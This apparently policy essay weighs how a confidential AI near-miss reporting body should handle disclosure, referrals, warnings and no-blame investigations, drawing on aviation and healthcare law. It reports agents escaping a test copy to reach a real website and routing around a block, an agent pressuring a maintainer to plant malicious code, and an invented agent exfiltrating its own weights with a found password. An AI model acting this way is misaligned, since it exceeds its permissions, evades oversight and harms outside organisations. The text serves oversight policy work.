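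The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents identified the site as a copy, found the real site's IP address and connected to it directly. When Trajectory Labs blocked direct connections, one agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service. From 26 October Epoch knowingly took part in further tests, and agents reached its real systems again. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

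The case shows that openness can add information. Epoch could see what the agents did to its website but relied on Trajectory Labs to identify the model. Trajectory Labs could also explain the instructions and the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted it had not asked Epoch's permission and had lacked some safeguards. Trajectory Labs now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking, and is preparing guidance for others. All this happened within weeks and without a promise of confidentiality.

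A second account also added to the public record of the British test in which an agent tried to plant malicious code. In October, Anthropic identified the model that had pressed the project's maintainer as its own Mythos 5. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic said it was "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. This suggests that correcting an agent may not be enough to stop it.

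Openness has so far worked best for cases that would probably have come out anyway. In both pairs of accounts, someone outside the organisation running the test had already noticed the events. Trajectory Labs had little to gain from silence, because Epoch could have published alone. A developer whose filter blocks an attempt has no partner that could publish the incident, and its engineers may have more to lose from an admission like Trajectory Labs'.

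### What publication can cost

If colleagues recognise an engineer in a published account, she may suffer for it, and other engineers will decide not to report. The body will see only a drop in reports, which could also mean that tests have become safer.

Disguising the organisations may not work for long either. On 25 September OpenAI published anonymised summaries of its agents' misbehaviour towards outside websites. The summaries described types of action, such as using exposed passwords, and mentioned governments and universities without naming them. Within hours the New York Times had named three US government departments and agencies, according to *What Also Happened*, a newsletter article by thezvi. Researchers at Transluce had found some of the activity independently. When outsiders can discover an event from traces on the internet, removing names from the developer's report protects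 nobody for long and makes the lesson harder to use.

Attackers can also learn from published reports, though the risk varies greatly from one report to another. A report that agents left messages in a package cache helps developers see what to lock and is of little use to criminals. A working method for breaking into a named product is much more useful to criminals until the maker has fixed the flaw, so the body should withhold the exact steps until then.

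Developers train AI models on text from the web, so a published report detailing how agents evaded a monitor could end up in the training data of later models. Nobody has shown that such accounts make models more evasive, and models have found these tricks without help. Still, a sensible precaution would be to keep full transcripts out of the open database and give them to researchers on request.

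### Who decides what stays secret

Accascina's rule for SAFE, that reports should be confidential and lessons public, is a good starting point, but it can give the public too little. A lesson is an analyst's interpretation of a report, and readers who see only the lesson cannot check it or notice what the analyst missed. ASRS publishes edited narratives as well as lessons, so other people can use its database for research. An AI reporting body should do the same when it can disguise the source, and otherwise let vetted researchers read fuller versions.

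A developer might also use the rule as an excuse not to comment on a failure, because it had already told the confidential body. The terms should state that filing a report does not replace a warning to a victim or a public disclosure that the law requires, and does not stop the company from publishing its own account. The public registry of significant incidents that scientists proposed in October would need equally clear terms if it ran alongside a confidential system.

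Some exceptions will still be necessary, but each party has a reason to want too many. The developer wants to avoid embarrassment. An affected organisation may want to hide how poor its security was. The body depends on developers for reports and may not want to upset them.

OpenAI says it will give each affected organisation the facts and let it decide whether and when to make the incident public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has said that weaknesses its agents found in other companies "will be their call to disclose or not", as The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs* reports. This policy helps a company that needs time to repair its systems, but it sets no time limit. thezvi relays Mackenzie Arnold's objection that other reporting regimes do not work this way, and adds that they allow a delay of 90 days at most. A developer could also use persuasion, payment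 or threats to keep the victim quiet.

Software security has a better arrangement. The CERT Coordination Center generally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a fix exists. The maker can argue for more time but cannot prevent publication. A near-miss body could also publish by default after a fixed period, during which the developer and any affected organisation could correct errors and ask for a delay. A small panel from outside the body's staff, with members such as a security researcher and a deployer, could decide disputed requests. Each delay would expire unless the panel renewed it.

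Outsiders could not tell whether the panel agreed too readily to withhold lessons, because they could not read the lessons it withheld. They could still see patterns in its decisions if the body published each year how many lessons it was holding back, how long it had held them, and whether developers, victims or its own staff had asked for the delay.

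## What to do when a report reveals serious danger or nothing gets fixed

Some reports describe a danger too urgent to leave until the next scheduled publication. A body without enforcement powers might learn that a developer's next test could do serious harm, ask the developer to stop, and be refused. It might also receive a third report of the same unfixed problem. Such cases are the hardest objection to separating reporting from enforcement, because the body would know about a danger that it had promised to keep secret and had no means of removing.

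### An upload that failed for lack of space

In an invented case, an agent repairing software inside a developer's network copies its own weights, about 800 gigabytes, and tries to send the copy to a university's storage account using a password it found in a shared file. The upload fails only because the account is almost full, and no weights leave the company.

An engineer reports this in confidence the next morning. The password still works, and the university does not know what happened. The developer's managers want to keep the agent running because a proper repair would take two weeks. A successful upload of 800 gigabytes would take 6,400 seconds at one gigabit per second, which is less than two hours. The body already has two reports, filed under the same coded name, of this developer's agents trying to reach outside storage.

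The AI reporting laws now in force do not cover near misses, so the body may be the only outsider that knows. It could respond in five ways:

| Response | What it could achieve here | Cost in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the possible victim | The university changes its password within hours, but the agent keeps running | Low, though the university may work out who the developer is |
| Refer the case to an enforcer | An order to stop the agent, if the enforcer has that power | High, unless the threshold is narrow and published in advance |
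| Publish a recommendation that requires a reply | Developers state within months whether they block such uploads | Low, if it goes to every developer |
| Withdraw protection if the fault remains | A reason to finish the repair | Moderate, because a developer that is behind schedule may stop reporting |
| Call in a separate investigator | An explanation of why the agent did it | Depends on who else can obtain the evidence |

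### Warning the people at risk

English health law offers a model for a narrow warning rule. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates failures of care without blaming anyone, and normally has to keep its evidence secret. The *Health and Care Act 2022* lets it disclose evidence if its chief investigator reasonably believes this is necessary to address "a serious and continuing risk" to patients or the public. The recipient must be able to address the risk, and HSSIB may disclose only as much as the recipient needs.

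Under a similar rule, the AI body could tell the university to change the password and check its records, without mentioning weights or naming the developer. The university might still identify the developer from the network address of the login attempt.

HSSIB may warn people but does not have to. A body that wanted to stay on good terms with developers might rarely use such a power. That is a reason to make warnings compulsory, but experience in psychotherapy suggests that doing so can cause harm. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens, and many states adopted similar duties. Griffin Edwards's *Doing Their Duty* (2014) compared states' laws and found that a compulsory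 duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.

That is a single study of a very different relationship. An engineer also has less to fear from a warning about a leaked password than a patient has from a warning about the patient's intentions. Requiring a warning therefore seems reasonable for AI when an identifiable person is in danger and can act on it. It would not help if a model's weights leaked and anyone could run it without safeguards, because the possible victims would be the general public, who could do little with a warning.

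The analysts would need protection too. An analyst who decides that nobody is in danger may look negligent if a break-in follows. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs safety reports in aviation, recommends that governments not take officials to court over assessments that were reasonable given what they knew at the time. Without similar protection, analysts would have an incentive to send warnings about everything.

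### Referral above a stated threshold

ASRS forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the reporter's name attached. The failed upload was not an accident, and it is unclear whether it was a crime, so an AI body would need its own threshold. A law could require it to refer a case to an enforcer when:

- the event could have killed people, caused very large damage or put a model's weights beyond the developer's control;
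- the same route is still open; and
- the developer has not closed the route or stopped the agent within 24 hours of the body's request.

The last condition lets a developer avoid referral by acting. This matters because referring every case could reduce the number of problems fixed. Suppose developers report ten serious near misses a year to a body that never refers cases, and fix six of them when asked. Suppose also that if the body referred every case, an enforcer would get 90 per cent of the reported problems fixed, but developers would report fewer. Automatic referral would then lead to more fixes only if developers still reported at least seven of the ten (6 / 0.9 = 6.7).

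| Share fixed at the body's request | Share fixed after referral | Fall in reports that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 67% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 80% | 90% | 11% |

Automatic referral helps most when developers ignore the body and least when they usually listen. Referring only the cases where a developer refuses to act keeps most of the benefit and gives cooperative developers little to fear. The table also doesn't count the lessons other companies miss when a report is never filed, which is another reason not to refer every case.

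The body could limit the damage to trust by sending only the facts an enforcer needs to act, such as which model is involved and which route is open. It would withhold the engineer's name and explanation. The law could let the enforcer order a stop but forbid it to base a fine on the referral.

A referral is useful only if the recipient can act on it. The White House task force has no clear legal power to stop a test, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create that power. A developer might still stop if asked, to keep the government's goodwill, but that possibility is a weak reason to break a promise of confidentiality.

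### Recommendations that require an answer

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents and publishes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. By law, the transport secretary must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the Department of Transportation and give reasons for rejecting any of them. The board tracks the replies and publicly grades them.

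Public pressure of this kind can be very slow. The NTSB began calling for automatic systems to stop trains before collisions around 1970. Congress made them compulsory on many lines only in 2008, after a crash at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

A reply within 90 days would therefore come too late to stop an agent that could try again this afternoon, but it would be more useful for fixing the weakness behind all three reports. Addressing a recommendation to the developer concerned would reveal who had reported, so the body could instead ask every developer to state publicly whether its agents can send large files to outside accounts. Readers would learn which companies had the weakness without learning which one had the near miss.

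Developers would need a legal duty to reply, because a company with a poor answer would otherwise say nothing. An enforcer could then punish silence without seeing any confidential report. A company that gave a false answer could also risk action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

### Protection that lapses

Setting a repair deadline when a developer first reports a failure would be better than denying protection on the third report of the same failure, which would mainly discourage the developer from filing that report. If the fault was still there after, say, 60 days, the developer would lose its penalty waiver for the first event, whether or not the failure had happened again. Reporting a second or third failure would not make its position worse.

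"Repair" would have to include containment. A developer may not know how to train a model to stop copying itself, but it can cut off the model's access to outside storage. The engineer should keep her own protection whatever the company does, because she cannot order the repair.

Under the European aviation regulation, people lose protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. A manager who kept the agent running unchanged after three attempts might lose protection under that standard.

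### How Europe runs two channels

European aviation has had both compulsory and voluntary reporting under this regulation since November 2015. Pilots, mechanics, controllers and certain other staff must report listed events that may pose a significant risk. They have 72 hours to report, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Staff can also voluntarily report anything else they consider a hazard, as can people the duty does not cover. If a voluntary report reveals a possible safety risk, the company that receives it must pass it on. An airline may therefore have to pass on a report that a baggage handler chose to make.

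The compulsory channel covers near collisions as well as collisions, so whether an event must be reported depends on the size of the risk, not on whether anyone was hurt. Pilots do not have to judge the danger from scratch each time because the European Commission publishes a list of reportable events.

A pilot gains little by choosing the wrong channel, because both give much the same protection. Governments should not bring cases over inadvertent violations that they learn of only through a report, although national criminal law takes precedence. Employers may not punish staff based on what a report contains. Victims' right to sue depends on national law.

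When a company's analysis reveals a risk, it must also send the authorities its preliminary results and planned remedies within 30 days, and normally its final results within three months. If the remedy is inadequate, the authorities must ensure that the company does more. These rules address the problem of reports that nobody acts on, but only because the authorities receiving them have enforcement powers.

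The European scheme protects individuals better than companies. National databases must not contain anyone's name, but they record the airline, and aviation regulators have full access to them. A government may ask an independent body to run the system, but the regulator would still have full access. An AI law that copied the scheme would reassure engineers more than their employers.

### Where to draw the line for AI

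In a 2024 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase argued for a hybrid reporting system for AI with three channels: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events the compulsory rules don't cover, and an easy way for the public to report. They thought voluntary reporting alone would miss many incidents, as it had in healthcare, and compulsory reporting alone would miss incidents legislators had not foreseen. They also suggested that a voluntary channel might reduce resistance to the compulsory one.

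Dixon and Frase wrote their proposal for a different problem, since they generally described an incident as an event that harmed someone, and the failed upload harmed nobody. They also left it to later work to decide which incidents must be reported, although a hybrid system depends on that decision.

For AI, whether a report is compulsory should probably depend on what the agent tried to do. The compulsory list could include attempts to copy model weights outside the company, enter someone else's system without permission, or disable monitoring. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour would be exempt only while the agent stayed inside the test. For a listed event, the authorities would get the factual notice and the reporting body would get the explanation. Reporting anything else, such as a wrong password that the system rejected, could stay voluntary.

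A company could exploit the boundary by filing a serious event as a minor near miss. It would get a time-stamped receipt, avoid the enforcer's attention and later claim that it had been open. The failed upload gives it several opportunities:

| How the developer might describe it | What the rules could say |
|---|---|
| "A storage limit blocked a file transfer" | The form asks what was in the file and who owned the destination |
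| "This happened during a test" | The exemption ends when an agent tries to reach a system outside the test |
| Three small reports, of a password, a large file and a failed connection | Actions by one agent in pursuit of one result count as one event |
| "We are still establishing whether it was serious" | The deadline runs from the attempt's discovery, not from a finding about its cause |

Under the European regulation, authorities review the risk rating that a company gives each event and can change it. An AI reporting body could similarly tell a developer that its report belongs in the compulsory channel and give it 72 hours to refile without penalty, which would protect developers that made an honest mistake. IAPS proposes legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and suggests that independent auditors could help detect it.

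But the body can reclassify a report only if it recognises the danger. If an engineer writes "large archive" on the form and doesn't mention model weights, an analyst may never ask what the archive contained. An auditor with access to the logs could find out, though perhaps months later.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

A reporting body collects many short accounts, but it may need someone else to spend months investigating one of them. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. The NTSB and HSSIB are two models for separating such an investigation from punishment.

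The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. It determines the probable cause of an accident but does not decide who is legally liable. Nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. This bar applies mainly to the board's analysis, so victims can generally use the factual records. A court can also allow limited access to a cockpit voice recording if a fair trial requires it.

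HSSIB gives more protection to what people say. The MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* explains that HSSIB can compel healthcare staff to cooperate but is then forbidden to disclose what they tell it, a legal protection called the "safe space". According to HSSIB's *Sharing information*, staff have used it to talk about team culture, earlier warnings that nobody heeded and other matters they might not want to raise with an employer. Knowingly or recklessly disclosing protected material is an offence. Other investigators can still interview the same people and obtain the same medical records under their own powers.

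Anyone can ask the High Court to order the disclosure of material held in the safe space. The court may do so only if the interests of justice outweigh the risks that people will be less willing to talk to investigators and that healthcare will become less safe as a result. HSSIB can argue against the request.

Courts have sometimes ordered the disclosure of investigators' files where the protection was weaker. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* describes a case in which people suing a Sheffield hospital trust won their application for disclosure. Another law firm, Clyde & Co (2023), reports that a court ordered disclosure where the parties disputed the facts and midwives' accounts were crucial to resolving the dispute. That is a worrying precedent for AI, because an engineer's account will be most valuable to a court when the logs are unclear.

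A court can also release recordings while protecting testimony. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed during an air show at Shoreham in southern England, killing 11 people on the ground. The police asked air accident investigators for their evidence, and in 2016 the High Court ordered the investigators to hand over film from cameras in the cockpit. It refused access to what the surviving pilot had told them, because disclosure could deter other pilots from talking. An AI law could similarly make it easier for courts to see an AI agent's logs than an engineer's interview.

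In May 2026, the British government planned to move HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* records MPs discussing safeguards, including a separate committee to oversee the investigations. The government dropped the plan in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

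The CQC itself had objected to the merger, warning that its regulators might go to court to obtain confidential evidence while its investigators fought to keep it secret, according to Patient Safety Learning. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* quotes its concern about a possible risk to patients "on which we cannot take action". In a July Commons debate, relayed in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, an MP raised the opposite worry, that staff would say less to a regulator with a legal duty to act on what it hears. After a merger, the CQC would therefore still have had to choose between knowing about a danger without acting and acting in a way that discouraged people from talking.

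### What an AI investigator would need

To explain the failed upload, an investigator would need the exact version of the model that attempted it. Developers keep training their models, so last week's version may no longer exist unless someone saved it. The investigator would also need the agent's instructions, its tools, the shared file with the password, the network logs and a way to run everything again.

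Ortega proposes giving a government agency extensive "black-box" access to AI models, so it can enter inputs and observe what the models do, and some "white-box" access to their internal workings. He notes that current tools cannot reliably extract a model's reasons for an action. The agency would also be an enforcer, because it could coordinate emergency containment and require developers to improve their security. A no-blame investigator could have the same access without the power to give orders.

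To test possible causes, investigators could rerun the incident without the password, with a different task, or after telling the agent that the developer planned to replace it, and see whether it still tried to copy itself. They would need many runs. If the agent makes no attempt in 100 independent reruns, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, at 95 per cent confidence). That would mean up to 300 attempts in 10,000 real tasks. The agent might also detect that a rerun is a test and behave better.

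The investigator should not take away a copy of the model's weights, because that copy could be stolen. It could instead work on isolated computers at the developer's premises, with its own staff controlling the test. Dixon and Frase also want developers to build in automatic recording, like a flight recorder, though they acknowledge concerns about security and trade secrets. Recording would be particularly useful if it captured the model version and its environment at the moment an agent broke a rule.

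The investigator would need a legal right to all of this, because a developer that lets outsiders in voluntarily can limit what they examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

### When the body depends on developers' goodwill

An organisation is "captured" when it starts to serve the interests of the companies it is meant to examine. This can happen to a reporting body without bribery, because it needs developers to send reports, answer calls and explain unfamiliar systems, and its analysts may hope to work for a developer one day. An analyst might describe the failed upload as a "storage configuration problem", which is accurate but leaves out that the agent tried to copy itself.

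An enforcer can also become too friendly with a company, as the FAA inspector did with Southwest Airlines. But a body without powers has an additional weakness, because a developer that dislikes its findings can stop reporting. Confidentiality also makes overly lenient findings harder to detect.

Legal powers can help an investigator stay independent, as the NTSB shows. It relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help and makes them formal parties to its investigations. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study for the board published in 2000, warned that these companies also face lawsuits over the same accidents, which gives them a reason to influence the findings. In 2024 Boeing told journalists unpublished details about a door panel that came off one of its aircraft in flight, and the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. The board was able to do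 this because it could still subpoena whatever it needed from Boeing.

A voluntary reporting body could not treat a developer that way, so it would need other safeguards:

- Developers could comment on draft findings, as organisations do with HSSIB's reports, but the body would record every change they asked for. An outside reviewer would read a sample of the drafts and compare them with the original reports.
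- Senior analysts would have to wait a year or two before joining a developer they had dealt with.
- Staff who disagreed with a finding could publish a dissent with the identifying details removed.
- A separate investigator could open a case without the reporting body's agreement, perhaps after a report from a victim or an employee.

Each of these options has limits. The outside reviewer may come from the same small group of experts as the people whose work they review, and want the same jobs. A long waiting period would protect independence but make it harder to recruit people who understand the newest models. It can be hard to keep a dissent from identifying the developer when only five could have had the near miss. A separate investigator can open its own case only if it hears about the event from somebody else.

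The investigator must also be free to choose its cases. HSSIB's witness told MPs in June that it would be concerning if someone told the body not to investigate something, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*. An AI investigator could publish the number of cases it declined and its general reasons. Readers could then see a sudden fall in investigations, but they couldn't tell whether the declined cases included the upload that nearly succeeded.
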